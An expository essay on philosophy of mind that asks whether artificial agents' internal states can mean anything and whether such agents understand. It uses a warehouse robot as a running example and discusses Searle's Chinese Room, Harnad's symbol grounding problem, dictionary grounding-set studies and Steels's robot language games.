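# Meaning and Understanding in Artificial Agents

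## What it would take for an agent's internal states to mean something

Philosophers of mind and language, cognitive scientists and computer scientists all study meaning and understanding in artificial agents. They ask whether a machine's internal states can be about things in the world, and whether a machine with such states can understand anything. The question is older than computers. Descartes claimed that no machine could arrange words to answer sensibly whatever anyone said to it. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) observes that today's chatbots appear to challenge this claim. Two later arguments shaped the current debate. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is never enough for understanding, and in 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued that a system that only relates symbols to other symbols never connects any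 of them to things. Language models, neural networks that can learn from text alone to write fluently about almost anything, have revived both arguments.

A simple robot is enough to raise the main questions. It carries boxes around a warehouse with several charging docks, each marked by a blue light. A state in the robot's control network, C, switches on at charging docks. When the battery is low, C steers the robot to a dock. C also makes the robot print the word "charger". This has worked for months. What would make C mean *charger*? If C does mean that, what more would it take for the robot to understand the word it prints?

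### What C is, and what C is about

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the physical or computational state that does the representing, from its content. In the robot, the vehicle might be a pattern of activation over a few hundred units of the network, which an engineer could describe completely in numbers without mentioning docks. The content is what the vehicle is about, and it determines when the vehicle is correct. When a blue lamp on a forklift sets off C, C is in error if it means *charger* but not if it means *blue light*. Martínez (2025) notes in *Mental Representation* that the word "vehicle" is convenient because it lets people discuss a state before they have decided what content it carries, or whether it carries any.

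That last doubt is serious, because many states correlate with something without representing anything. Martínez gives the example of tree rings. An onlooker can read a tree's age from them, but no part of the tree uses them, so they represent nothing to the tree. The robot's steering system does use C, but that may not be enough to make C a representation. Some cognitive scientists hold that clever behaviour can often replace internal representation. On their account, a fielder can catch a ball by running so that it appears to move at constant velocity, without calculating where it will land. The robot might dock in a similar way, by turning until the blue patch is in the middle of its camera image and then driving forward. Liberal theorists would still count C as a representation. Stricter theorists would do so only if treating C as having content explained something about the robot that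 a purely causal account leaves out.

Suppose that C passes. Its content could still be *charger*, *blue light*, or *a certain pattern on the camera*. According to Martínez, theorists widely agree that a good theory must allow a state to be about the distant thing and not only about the last link in the chain that leads to the state. This requirement allows *charger* as the content of C but doesn't establish it. C may also have two sorts of content at once. It carries the information that a dock is here, which philosophers call indicative content, and when the battery is low it works as an instruction to go there, which they call imperative content.

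### Original and derived meaning

The robot's manual lists C as "the charger state". Engineers who read the manual take C to be about chargers, and their interpretation gives C a derived meaning, much as drivers and the highway code give a road sign its meaning. Now suppose the company loses the manual and nobody remembers what C was for, but the robot keeps docking. If C is still about chargers, it has original meaning, which a state has independently of any interpreter. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) calls derived meaning "extrinsic" and original meaning "intrinsic". On its account, words that ants happen to trace in the sand have only extrinsic meaning, because without a reader they are just a shape.

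A state can have original meaning even if humans helped produce it. An engineer may have built C, and a child learns the word "charger" from other people. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard this dependence as harmless. They care whether the state would still mean what it does if nobody were there to interpret it.

The printed word "charger" gets its meaning from English speakers, and the robot would dock just as well if it printed "XQ7". So the printout could mean *charger* even if C meant nothing, just as a photocopied page means what its author wrote. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the photocopier comparison fails for language models, because most of the sentences a model produces are new and have no human author whose meaning they could repeat. They therefore look to the model's internal states. If those states have original content and cause the output, then the output gets its meaning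 from them.

### Content is one matter, understanding another

Even if C has original meaning, the robot may not grasp that chargers supply electricity, that a dock with a cut cable is useless, or that the thing a person plugs a phone into is also a charger. It may reliably produce the right word for docks without grasping what follows from something being a charger. Such a robot lacks understanding, but philosophers disagree about what exactly is missing.

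Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can have states with content, but they do not claim that the models understand. They write that grounded states may be an important step toward understanding but are unlikely to be enough for it. In a later blog post about their paper, they repeated that having content does not entail understanding language. A reader, Wolfgang Stegemann, replied that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. That is true, but it does not count against their claim, which is about content rather than understanding. Stegemann did challenge that claim when he denied that causal relations of any kind, however complex, could make a state be about something.

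Searle's argument has a similar gap. He originally concluded that a person in a room could follow the steps of a program that simulates a Chinese speaker and still understand no Chinese. He later restated this conclusion in terms of intentionality, the property of being about something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the 1980 argument does not directly support that restatement. A critic could grant that the person in the room understands no Chinese and still hold that some state in the room is about something.

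Not every theory of meaning allows this separation between meaning and understanding, however. If the meaning of "charger" consists in what follows from calling something a charger, then a state with no connection to those consequences cannot mean *charger*. The robot's failure to understand the word would then also be a reason to deny that C means *charger*.

### Five things that people call grounding

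Harnad's worry is known as the symbol grounding problem. Much of the confusion around it comes from the word "grounding", for which Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five uses.

- Referential grounding connects a representation to something in the world. The word "Paris" refers to a city, and so, arguably, does a map of Paris.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects a representation to sensory or motor representations in the same system, as when "football" brings with it the look of the pitch and the movement of kicking.
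- Relational grounding connects a representation to other representations of the same sort. Someone who learns that bachelors are unmarried males ties "bachelor" to "unmarried" and "male".
- Communicative grounding is the work that speakers do to reach a shared interpretation, for instance when a listener asks for a garbled sentence again.
- Epistemic grounding connects words to a store of knowledge. MYCIN, an early program for diagnosing blood infections, searched a stored set of medical rules and facts to suggest a diagnosis.

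An engineer could give the robot most of these without determining what C is about. She could link C to a stored picture of a blue light, to a state that tracks the battery, and to the entry for docks in a maintenance database. She and the robot could also agree on "charger" as their common word. But the picture is itself a representation, and something has to make it a picture of a dock. The same is true of the battery state and the database entry. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore conclude that only referential grounding answers Harnad's problem. The other four kinds connect representations to further representations, or presuppose that some of them already have meaning. They allow one exception for words like "and", whose meaning may be nothing more than the inferences they license, so relational grounding could be enough.

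In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) accepts that only referential grounding is relevant here, but denies that anyone has yet shown how language models achieve it. Others will reject the claim that only referential grounding is relevant. Eliminating the other kinds assumes that "charger" must first refer to chargers, and only then acquires its links to other words. Someone who thinks that most words, like "and", get their meaning from their role in inferences has no reason to accept this. Even so, it is simplest to reserve the unqualified word "grounding" for reference, since that is the link whose existence is in dispute.

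### How present systems are made

C could be something that a programmer wrote by hand. The internal states of current AI systems come about differently, and several of the arguments over meaning turn on how. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers called an embedding, and then passes the vectors through many layers. At each layer a mechanism called attention adjusts the vector for one token in the light of others, so that the vector for "charger" comes to differ between a sentence about phones and a sentence about cavalry horses. Tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with nearby vectors. From the final vectors the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the ones before it:

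P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

During pretraining, a program compares this prediction with the token that actually came next in a text. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7 and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The program then changes the network's numerical weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over text that can total trillions of words. To generate text, the model picks a likely next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process.

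Pretraining yields a system that continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further. In instruction tuning, they train the model on example requests with suitable answers. In preference tuning, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, by standards such as helpfulness and factual accuracy. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which estimates how people would rate an answer. The language model then learns to produce answers that score well without straying too far from its earlier behaviour. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answers while lowering that of the rejected ones. Some philosophers attach great weight to this stage because accuracy depends on how things are, not only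 on how people write.

Developers also train systems on the results of the systems' own actions. An AI agent typically combines one or more language models with tools such as search, memory and the ability to run code. It can attempt a programming task many times while an automatic check records which attempts passed, and training then makes the steps that led to success more likely. For robots, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to Google's Gemini Robotics and the π series from the company Physical Intelligence. Developers train these models on images, language, the robot's readings of its own body, records of actions and descriptions of the task. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that at least some of the resulting internal states persist because they help the system choose actions that bring about the right result. Interaction in the full sense requires more than records, because the agent's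 own actions must change what it senses next and the results must shape its later behaviour.

A language model's training objective cannot settle whether its states represent anything besides tokens, so someone has to examine the trained network. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model only predicts tokens, and therefore cannot represent anything else, because the first stage of its training was token prediction. The inference ignores the later stages and confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full account of what the system does. Pointing out the fallacy does not show that any state in a language model is about chargers. With agents, it is also unclear which states to examine. The vehicle might be a state of the language model, of a planning module, or of the whole assembly as it runs, and Coelho Mollo and Millière leave this open.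 The warehouse robot is an easier case because C is in one place.

### Six positions and where they part

How much agreement there is about content depends on whom one asks. The philosopher Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, wrote in 2018 that no theory of how mental representations get their meaning was yet widely accepted. Coelho Mollo and Millière report a broad consensus on the main ingredients, namely causal links to the world and a history that gives a state its function. Both can be right, since people may agree on ingredients and still quarrel over the recipe. But the consensus holds among philosophers who expect a naturalistic theory of content to succeed, and several of the positions in the debate over machines lie outside it:

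1. No program understands anything merely by running, and putting the program inside a robot does not help.
2. Symbols get their meaning through a system's own sensing and acting.
3. A state's content comes from a history of selection, by evolution, learning or training, that gave the state its job.
4. The relations among a system's internal states fix what those states are about.
5. Understanding a word requires giving reasons for applying it and answering to the reasons of others.
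6. A system can inherit meaning from the people whose words it uses, or have it because ascribing beliefs and intentions best explains its behaviour, with no contact of its own with the world.

They part on four points:

- whether relations alone can match internal states to particular things;
- whether language models use the internal structures that mirror the world, or merely contain them;
- what interaction adds to learning from text;
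- which tests can separate understanding from labelling.

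## The view that no program understands, even inside a robot

The first of the six positions rests on a thought experiment. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, aimed it at programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, receives it burned to a crisp and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a person will answer no, even though the story doesn't explicitly say so. Schank's programs could do the same because they stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Searle accepted the use of such programs as tools for studying the mind, which he called weak AI. He rejected strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands the story and that its program explains how people understand it.

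### The Chinese Room

Searle imagines being locked in a room. He knows no Chinese and could not tell Chinese writing from Japanese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese symbols and rules in English for matching symbols in one batch to symbols in another and for handing certain symbols back. The rules are formal, meaning that he identifies each symbol only by its shape. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he returns answers and the rules the program. Eventually his answers become as good as a native speaker's.

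The same people also give him stories and questions in English, and he answers those too. To an outsider the two performances are equally good, yet he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. In the Chinese case he has everything that the program could give him, so whatever he has in the English case must be something else. The argument runs as follows:

1. If running a certain program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
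2. A person who knows no Chinese could run any such program by following its rules.
3. That person would still understand no Chinese.
4. So running a program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle's argument can be extended from Schank's programs, which manipulated symbols by explicit rules, to neural networks, because a person with a printed list of the weights could in principle do a network's arithmetic by hand. Searle considered a more extreme version, a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagined a man running it by opening and closing valves in an enormous set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and concluded that neither the man nor the pipes understood Chinese. The scale of such a task is a reason to be wary of intuitions about whether the whole system understands. A language model with 100 billion weights needs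 roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions per token, so a person doing one a second would take more than 6,000 years to produce a single token. Premise 3 is unaffected, because it concerns only the man, and he would know no more Chinese at the end than at the start.

Searle's conclusion is narrower than is often supposed. He thinks that machines can think, because brains are machines, and he takes it as an empirical fact that processes in the brain produce intentionality. If programs are never enough for intentionality, the brain cannot produce it just by running one, and an engineer who wants to build a mind must duplicate the relevant causal powers of the brain. Searle allows that some other material might have those powers, and compares this to asking whether photosynthesis could occur with a chemistry different from chlorophyll's. He is certain that stones, toilet paper and water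 pipes lack them, but his argument does not establish this. It rules out the program as the source of understanding and leaves open whether the hardware running the program has the right powers for some other reason. Searle never says which powers matter, so nobody can check whether a machine has them.

### The systems reply

Researchers at Berkeley answered that although the man does not understand Chinese, he is part of a larger system that does, which also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the store of symbols. Searle replied by imagining that the man memorises the rules and symbols, does all the calculations in his head and works outdoors. The whole system is now inside the man, and he still understands no Chinese, so Searle concluded that the system doesn't either.

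A defender might say that the man now contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle thought the two were not remotely alike, because through the English subsystem the man knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while through the Chinese one he knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". Searle thought the only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding was its correct output, and the dispute was about whether correct output is enough. He added that a stomach can also be described as taking in information, processing it and producing more, so if that were enough for understanding, stomachs would understand things.

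John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought that this missed the point. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), he called the man Mr. Hyde and the process the man carries out Dr. Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but McCarthy held that Jekyll does, provided that certain other conditions for understanding are met. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later objected similarly in *The New York Review of Books* that nobody had claimed that bits of paper give the man new powers, only that the whole system has powers he lacks.

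A laptop, for comparison, can emulate an old games console, and the emulated console can run games that the laptop's own operating system cannot. Everything in the console is also in the laptop, but we can't infer what one can run from what the other can. Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, agrees that the man's failure to understand Chinese does not show that the system fails to understand it. But he thinks it still has to be explained how a system could understand Chinese when the part that manipulates the symbols does not. He restates the main argument without the man: manipulating symbols by their form is not enough for meaning, a computer does nothing else, and so a computer will not acquire meaning.

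In this version the room illustrates the first premise but no longer proves it. A supporter of the systems reply can reject the premise, but she then needs some reason besides good answers to think that the system understands. The stomach example is easier for her to answer, because anyone who reads digestion as a conversation about restaurants has to make up the conversation, while the room's answers fit the questions no matter who reads them.

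### The robot reply and Fodor's objection

The premise that a computer only manipulates symbols is hardest to accept for a machine with a camera and wheels. A group at Yale proposed putting the computer inside a robot that could see, walk and hammer nails, and claimed that such a robot would understand. Searle first pointed out that this proposal gives up strong AI, because it adds causal relations with the outside world to the program. Then he imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of the symbols he sends out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this. He is still matching shapes to shapes, so in his view the camera and motors add no understanding.

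Putting the man inside the warehouse robot extends the argument to interaction. He receives a string of symbols, looks it up and sends out another. The wheels turn, and a different string arrives. The robot's actions affect what he receives next, and he might notice that one string tends to follow another, but he still has no way to discover that any of them has to do with docks.

Searle allowed that if a rule told a man to pass the salt whenever somebody held up a certain sign, the man would soon guess that the sign meant "pass the salt". But he could guess this only because he can see the sign and already knows what salt is, and by then he is doing more than running a program. Interaction can therefore teach new meanings to an agent that already has meaningful states, but Searle claims it cannot give a program its first meaningful states.

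Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who spent much of his career defending the idea that thinking is computation, agreed with Searle that running a program is not enough for understanding, but he rejected Searle's answer to the robot reply. In *Searle on what only brains can do*, a comment published with Searle's paper in 1980, he argued that the right kind of causal link between a device's symbols and things in the world might give the symbols content. On this view, Searle had shown only that one peculiar link, which runs through a man in the robot's head, is the wrong kind. Similarly, if a friend describes a tree to me over the telephone, the tree has helped to cause my belief about it, but I have not seen the tree. This does not show that seeing has nothing to do with causal links.

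Searle replied that connecting the Chinese symbol for egg foo yung to the dish, by whatever means, contributes nothing unless the man learns from the connection what the symbol means. Even then, Searle argued, the connection matters only because it produced his grasp of the meaning. Searle also asked which causal links were the right kind, and Fodor could not say.

The dilemma works only if a symbol has no content until somebody inside the system interprets it, which Fodor denies with good reason. No neuron in a person's visual cortex knows that it is responding to a tree. If every symbol needed an inner interpreter, the interpreter's own thoughts would need one too, without end. Searle can stop the regress by saying that brains produce states that mean something without being interpreted, but then he must explain why a robot suitably connected to the world could not have such states too.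 His example shows that the man understands nothing, but it does not show that the robot's states lack content. Fodor's position is weak because it does not explain what kind of connection gives a symbol its content, which later theories try to do.

### The octopus

Forty years after Searle, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller devised a similar thought experiment for systems that learn from text. Williams (2025) recounts it in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A super-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts B off and starts answering A itself,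 sending the sort of messages B would have sent.

Bender and Koller test the octopus with two messages. In the first, A has invented a catapult for coconuts, sends instructions for building one and asks what B thinks. The octopus has never connected the word "coconut" with any object, so it could not build the catapult, but it can send the kind of praise that B used to send, and A may be satisfied. In the second, an angry bear is chasing A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail here, because stock replies are useless and a helpful answer depends on knowing which things in the world the words stand for. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them, which is usually about something outside language. The octopus has had access only to the expressions, much like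 Harnad's learner who has only a Chinese dictionary.

Bender and Koller's octopus fails to understand for a different reason than the man in Searle's Chinese Room. Searle's man would not understand Chinese no matter how he got his rules or where the symbols came from. The octopus is an intelligent animal with a mind and the causal powers of a brain, but it has no experience of coconuts in connection with the word. It might begin to learn if it could watch A point at a coconut and send the signal. The argument therefore does not help Searle against the robot reply, and if anything it favours the robot. It also does not apply directly to systems trained on images or on the results of their own actions.

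The other addition is a prediction that learning from form alone would break down in a case like the bear's. Searle grants his man perfect answers from the start, so no performance could count against his argument. Bender and Koller's prediction has turned out to be wrong, since current language models give sensible advice about bears and sticks. These models have learned from far more text than the octopus, which had only the conversations of two islanders, and some of that text describes bears. But Bender and Koller held that no amount of text would be enough. Good advice does not prove that a model's words refer to bears, but the case against reference can no longer rely on the model getting the answer wrong.

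The intuition that the octopus could not mean coconuts by "coconut" remains. Williams notes that it is most forceful for someone who thinks that only causal or informational links to the world can give a state content about the world. Some philosophers reject that assumption and hold that relations among words or internal states can provide such content. One could also accept the assumption and argue that the model is linked to coconuts indirectly, because coconuts lead people to use the word and the model's states track the word. Williams sees a serious obstacle to this reply. People constantly write about things that are absent, imaginary or still to come, so the appearance of "coconut" in a text is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby.

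### Whether understanding needs experience

Another explanation is that the man in the room lacks the conscious experience of understanding. Hearing a sentence feels different when you know the language. Philosophers who defend phenomenal intentionality build on differences like this. They hold that some mental states are about things because of what it is like to be in them, and that all other original meaning depends on these states.

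Defenders of this view start their main argument from the difficulty about C, whose causal connections seem to fit *charger*, *blue light* and *a certain pattern on the camera* about equally well. A person's perception of a charger also depends on a causal chain through light and the retina. Yet when she thinks about a charger she is not thinking about a pattern on her retina, and she seems to know this without studying the chain. If the content of a thought or state is definite but causal connections don't settle it, something else must. The defenders say that conscious experience does, which would mean that a system with no experience has at most derived meaning. Searle too believed that only beings capable of conscious states could have intentional ones, though he said he did not know how to demonstrate it.

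The view that thoughts get their content from experience faces two difficulties. People know what "charger" means while they are asleep, so defenders have to explain how a state that nobody is experiencing gets its content from experience. They usually say that the state could become conscious or that it is suitably connected to states that are. The second difficulty, which is harder, is that different things can look the same. A blue lamp on a forklift and a blue light on a dock might look exactly alike, so the experience of seeing them would be the same. Experience alone would not make a thought be about one rather than the other, so the thinker's causal connections seem to be needed too.

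Müller divides the problem of grounding meaning into an easy problem and a hard one. He follows the philosopher David Chalmers, who distinguished the easy problem of explaining what conscious creatures can do from the hard problem of explaining why any of it comes with experience. The easy problem of grounding is to explain the function of meaning, and the behaviour that goes with it, and to reproduce both in artificial agents. The hard problem is to explain how anything physical gives rise to meaning at all. Müller ties this problem to consciousness because he regards the experience of understanding as an elementary part of understanding. Solving it would require solving the hard problem of consciousness, and if that problem turns out to be badly posed, this one might be too. He recommends working on the easy problem, but he does not think that solving it would help solve the hard one. In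 his view, a robot that communicates successfully has modelled part of what language does, but this does not produce meaning, just as a model of lactation does not produce milk.

Functionalists deny that understanding involves anything beyond its causal role. They define mental states by their causal roles, regardless of what plays those roles, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies their theory as the target of Searle's wider argument. For a functionalist, someone understands the hamburger story if reading it puts her into states that lead to the right inferences, answers and actions. Functionalists can accept that understanding usually comes with a feeling and still deny that the feeling is the understanding. As an earlier edition of the Encyclopedia notes, someone who takes this view could say that a program creates understanding without creating consciousness, and that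 a robot could be conscious without understanding any language.

Suppose that two systems draw the same inferences, correct the same mistakes and learn equally fast, but only one of them has experiences. A functionalist will ask what the system without experiences has failed to understand, and it is hard to name anything. Searle answers that it has only simulated understanding, just as a computer model of a rainstorm does not make anything wet. This comparison fails if understanding is more like addition, because a machine that simulates adding two numbers also arrives at their sum. Searle rejects even the addition example, since a computer that types "4" when asked for two plus two has no idea that "4" means 4. The two sides therefore disagree about what understanding is, and the Chinese room thought experiment cannot settle this because both already agree that the man in the room understands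 no Chinese.

### What the view implies for C

On Searle's view, C means nothing to the robot and has only derived meaning, which comes from the engineers. The same would be true if the robot had learned C from months of docking instead of getting it from a programmer, because the man could carry out the learning procedure too, raising and lowering numbers by rules whose purpose he does not know. When a forklift's lamp sets C off, the robot goes to the wrong place only by the standards of people who want it charged. The robot also does not understand the word it prints.

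More practice and better cameras would not change this verdict. Searle would require the robot's hardware to have whatever causal powers allow brains to produce intentionality, and a defender of phenomenal intentionality would require that there be something it is like to be the robot. The engineer has no way to measure whether the robot meets either condition. Fodor's objection is also stronger here than in the thought experiment, because no man sits inside the real robot. Light from the dock switches C on and C turns the wheels, with nobody in between whose ignorance could count against the link.

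## The view that symbols get meaning through sensing and acting

Fodor thought that the right kind of causal link to the world would give a robot's symbols content, but he could not say which kind was right. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, objected that proposals to connect symbols to the world "in the right way" leave most of thought unexplained, because picking out the things that symbols refer to is nearly the whole problem. He proposed that a system's symbols get their meaning from its own ability to recognise and deal with the things they stand for.

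### Symbol systems and the Chinese dictionary

Harnad defined symbol systems narrowly. A system has to meet eight conditions:

1. It contains physical tokens with arbitrary shapes, such as marks on paper or states of a computer's memory.
2. Explicit rules govern what happens to the tokens.
3. The rules themselves consist of tokens.
4. The rules respond only to the shapes of tokens, never to their meaning.
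5. The rules work by combining and recombining tokens.
6. Some tokens are basic.
7. Others are strings made of basic ones.
8. An observer can systematically interpret the whole system as being about something.

A thermostat is not a symbol system by Harnad's definition, because it acts as if it followed a rule to turn on the furnace below 70 degrees but contains no such rule written out in tokens. The grounding problem comes from the definition's eighth condition, that the symbols can be interpreted as meaning something. An observer can interpret them as being about hamburgers, but that gives them only derived meaning. Harnad asked how the interpretation could belong to the system itself.

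Harnad illustrated the problem with a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Someone who knows no Chinese looks up a string of characters, finds more strings, looks those up too, and never reaches anything she understands. Harnad thought an adult might still learn Chinese this way, with great difficulty, since codebreakers do something similar using their first language and their knowledge of the world. But he thought no one could learn Chinese as a first language this way. He wrote in a footnote that adding the whole of Chinese literature would not help.

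That footnote matters for language models because they do not meet Harnad's definition of a symbol system. He held in 1990 that neural networks are not symbol systems, and that they escape the symbol grounding problem as long as they aren't meant to be. But a model that learns only from text is in much the same position as the learner with the dictionary and the library, however it finds patterns in that text.

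### Icons, categories and descriptions

Harnad's solution starts with iconic representations, which are internal copies of the patterns that things cast on the senses. An animal can compare its icons of two horses to tell them apart and judge how alike they are. But it can't use icons alone to identify both as horses, because there are endlessly many views of horses, and they shade into views of mules and donkeys.

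To identify a horse, an animal needs a categorical representation, a filter that keeps only the features that reliably distinguish horses from things it might mistake for horses. Evolution may supply a few of these filters, but Harnad thought that animals learn most of them by trial and error, with feedback about mistakes. He suggested that a neural network could do this learning. The network would find the features itself and use them to connect the name "horse" to horses.

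Names connected in this way can then form descriptions. Suppose that a learner has grounded "horse" and "stripes" by experience. Someone tells her that a zebra is a horse with stripes:

"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

Someone who can already recognise horses and stripes, and is told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could recognise a zebra the first time she saw one. The word "zebra" is grounded through the words "horse" and "stripes", and Harnad thought the rest of a language could be built up similarly.

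In Harnad's account, meaning requires both a causal link between names and things and the ability to combine names into propositions, which can be true or false. Icons and filters do not mean anything by themselves. An icon of a horse no more means a horse than the image in a camera does. A system that reliably produces "horse" in front of horses is not yet saying that this is a horse, because it has only what he calls "an inert taxonomy", a set of names that it cannot yet combine into statements.

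This helps with the warehouse robot's stored picture, which seemed to need something further to make it a picture of a dock. Harnad can reply that nothing inside the robot has to interpret the picture, because the filter's link to docks is causal and the robot acquired it by dealing with docks. He still has to explain why the link is to docks rather than to the images that docks produce.

### How many words need direct grounding

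If some words get their meaning directly and the rest through definitions, how many of the first kind does a language need? Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, including Harnad, studied this question using four English dictionaries in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014). They treated each dictionary as a network, with an arrow from every defining word to the word it helps define.

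A reader with a small vocabulary can learn new words from a dictionary by looking them up in the right order, until she reaches a circle of definitions. If the dictionary defines "good" using "bad" and "bad" using "good", she has to learn one of them some other way. A starting vocabulary is therefore enough to learn the rest of the dictionary exactly when it includes at least one word from every circle. The researchers call such a vocabulary a grounding set.

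Finding the smallest grounding set is computationally hard, so they first made the dictionaries smaller. They removed every word that no definition uses, which left further words unused, and repeated this until they could remove no more. They call the remaining words, about a tenth of each dictionary, the kernel, and they searched it for the smallest grounding set.

| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest grounding set found |
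|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

In each dictionary, the set is between 1.3 and 1.5 percent of the words analysed. For the two larger dictionaries, the search ran for several days and came close to the minimum but may not have reached it. No particular list of words is essential, since each dictionary has a huge number of equally small grounding sets.

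The figures are also approximate because the researchers used only the first meaning of each word for each part of speech, and ignored word order and words like "if" and "off". Goulet, Blondin Massé and Abdenbi (2025), in *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions of Abstract Meaning*, tried to handle multiple meanings better by translating definitions from eight dictionaries into a notation that separates a word's senses, such as "admonish" meaning "warn" and "admonish" meaning "scold". The translation lost many definitions but produced larger kernels. They did not compute new minimal sets, so the 2014 figures are still the ones to use.

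Both studies found something awkward for Harnad. As Goulet and colleagues reduced their translated dictionaries, the remaining words were ones that people learn younger, but they were also more abstract. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues found that most of the kernel is a densely connected core. People learn the core's words early and use them often, but these words are less concrete than the rest of the kernel. Every minimal set they computed included some words from this core. If a circle of definitions contains only abstract words, a learner must learn at least one of them without a definition, and it is not obvious how she could do so by looking and touching. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues answer that abstract categories also have examples in experience, so a teacher can point to a case of misfortune and a case of good fortune. This is plausible for "misfortune" but less so for a word like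 "possible".

The studies count how many words a learner must acquire by some means other than definition, but they don't show that the learner must acquire those words through the senses.

### From T2 to T3

Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine's typed conversation is indistinguishable from a person's. Harnad calls this test T2. He thinks the right test is T3, which also requires a human's ability to recognise, handle and otherwise deal with the things the words refer to. A robot that passed T3 could discuss bread and also find it, slice it and notice that it had gone mouldy.

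In *Language writ large* (2025), a published dialogue with the language model GPT-4, Harnad explains why he thinks Searle's argument works against T2 but not T3. Any suitable machine can run a given program, so the man in the room can run it too. But sensing and moving also require physical parts, such as a camera and a hand, which the man cannot memorise as he does the rules, so he cannot become the whole robot. This seems right, though it shows only that Searle has not ruled out understanding in a T3 robot. Harnad accepts that passing T3 would not explain why there is a feeling of understanding, or guarantee that the robot had it. He wrote in 1990 that a system with the full range of human abilities is as close as we can hope to get.

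Harnad holds that language models, like dictionaries, have no grounding at all. A person can learn a word from a definition if she already knows what the defining words refer to. A model trained on text has no such starting vocabulary, so Harnad denies that it can ground words even indirectly. It can still teach a person what a zebra is, because a definition only needs to connect with the learner's experience. Later in 2025, Harnad wrote in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* that the models pass T2 by "cheating", using an enormous store of text written by people whose words are grounded. He also insisted that a system must be able to act on things, not merely receive input from them, so attaching a camera to a language model would not satisfy him.

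The verdict depends on Harnad's claim that all grounding starts with sensing and acting. The dictionary argument supports only the weaker claim that definitions alone are not enough, and someone who thinks text can connect to the world in another way can accept that claim. Treating T3 as necessary for grounding, as Harnad does in the later piece, is also a problem. The warehouse robot would quickly fail T3, yet a charger detector learned by trial and error is the kind of thing his 1990 account describes as the first step. If grounding is acquired word by word, a robot could have a little of it long before it could do everything a person can.

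### Robots that invent their own words

The roboticist Luc Steels thought engineers had already dealt with most of the symbol grounding problem. In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, Steels (2008) pointed out that in the early 1970s a robot called Shakey could obey an instruction to go to the next room and approach a big pyramid. But its designers had decided what counted as big and as a pyramid, and had programmed the connections. In later systems, robots learned categories from labelled examples, but people still chose the examples and supplied the words. Steels concluded that in both cases the meaning came from humans. He wanted robots that worked out for themselves which distinctions to draw and what to call them.

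His teams in Brussels and Paris built such robots, including humanoid ones about 60 centimetres tall, and had them play language games. In the colour guessing game, the robots start with no colour categories and no words. One round goes like this:

1. Two robots walk up to a table with several colour samples on it. One of them, chosen at random, acts as speaker and the other as hearer.
2. The speaker picks a sample, for example a pale blue one, but does not reveal which.
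3. It looks for a category that covers this sample and none of the others. A category is a region of colours around a typical example. If no category fits, the speaker creates a new one and adjusts its boundaries in later rounds.
4. It utters the word it has for the category. If it has none, it makes one up from random syllables, such as "wabado".
5. The hearer retrieves its own category for "wabado", checks which sample fits and points to it.
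6. The round succeeds if the hearer has pointed to the sample the speaker picked. Both robots then strengthen their link between the word and the category and weaken competing links. If the round fails, they weaken the link they used. A hearer that has never met the word uses the feedback to guess what it means.

At first, different robots invent different words for similar colours. Suppose that eight robots in a group of twenty use "wabado" for pale blue and three use "bolima". A speaker that says "wabado" is more likely to meet a hearer that knows the word, so it communicates successfully more often. Each success strengthens the speaker's link between the word and the colour, so it uses the word more. Other robots pick up "wabado", which makes success more likely still, and "bolima" dies out without any outside control. In Steels's experiment with twenty agents, communication came to succeed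 almost every time.

The agents' categories converged too. When the agents only practised telling colours apart, without naming them, they became good at it, but their categories varied much more between agents. Playing the naming game therefore affected how they divided up the colours, as well as what they called them.

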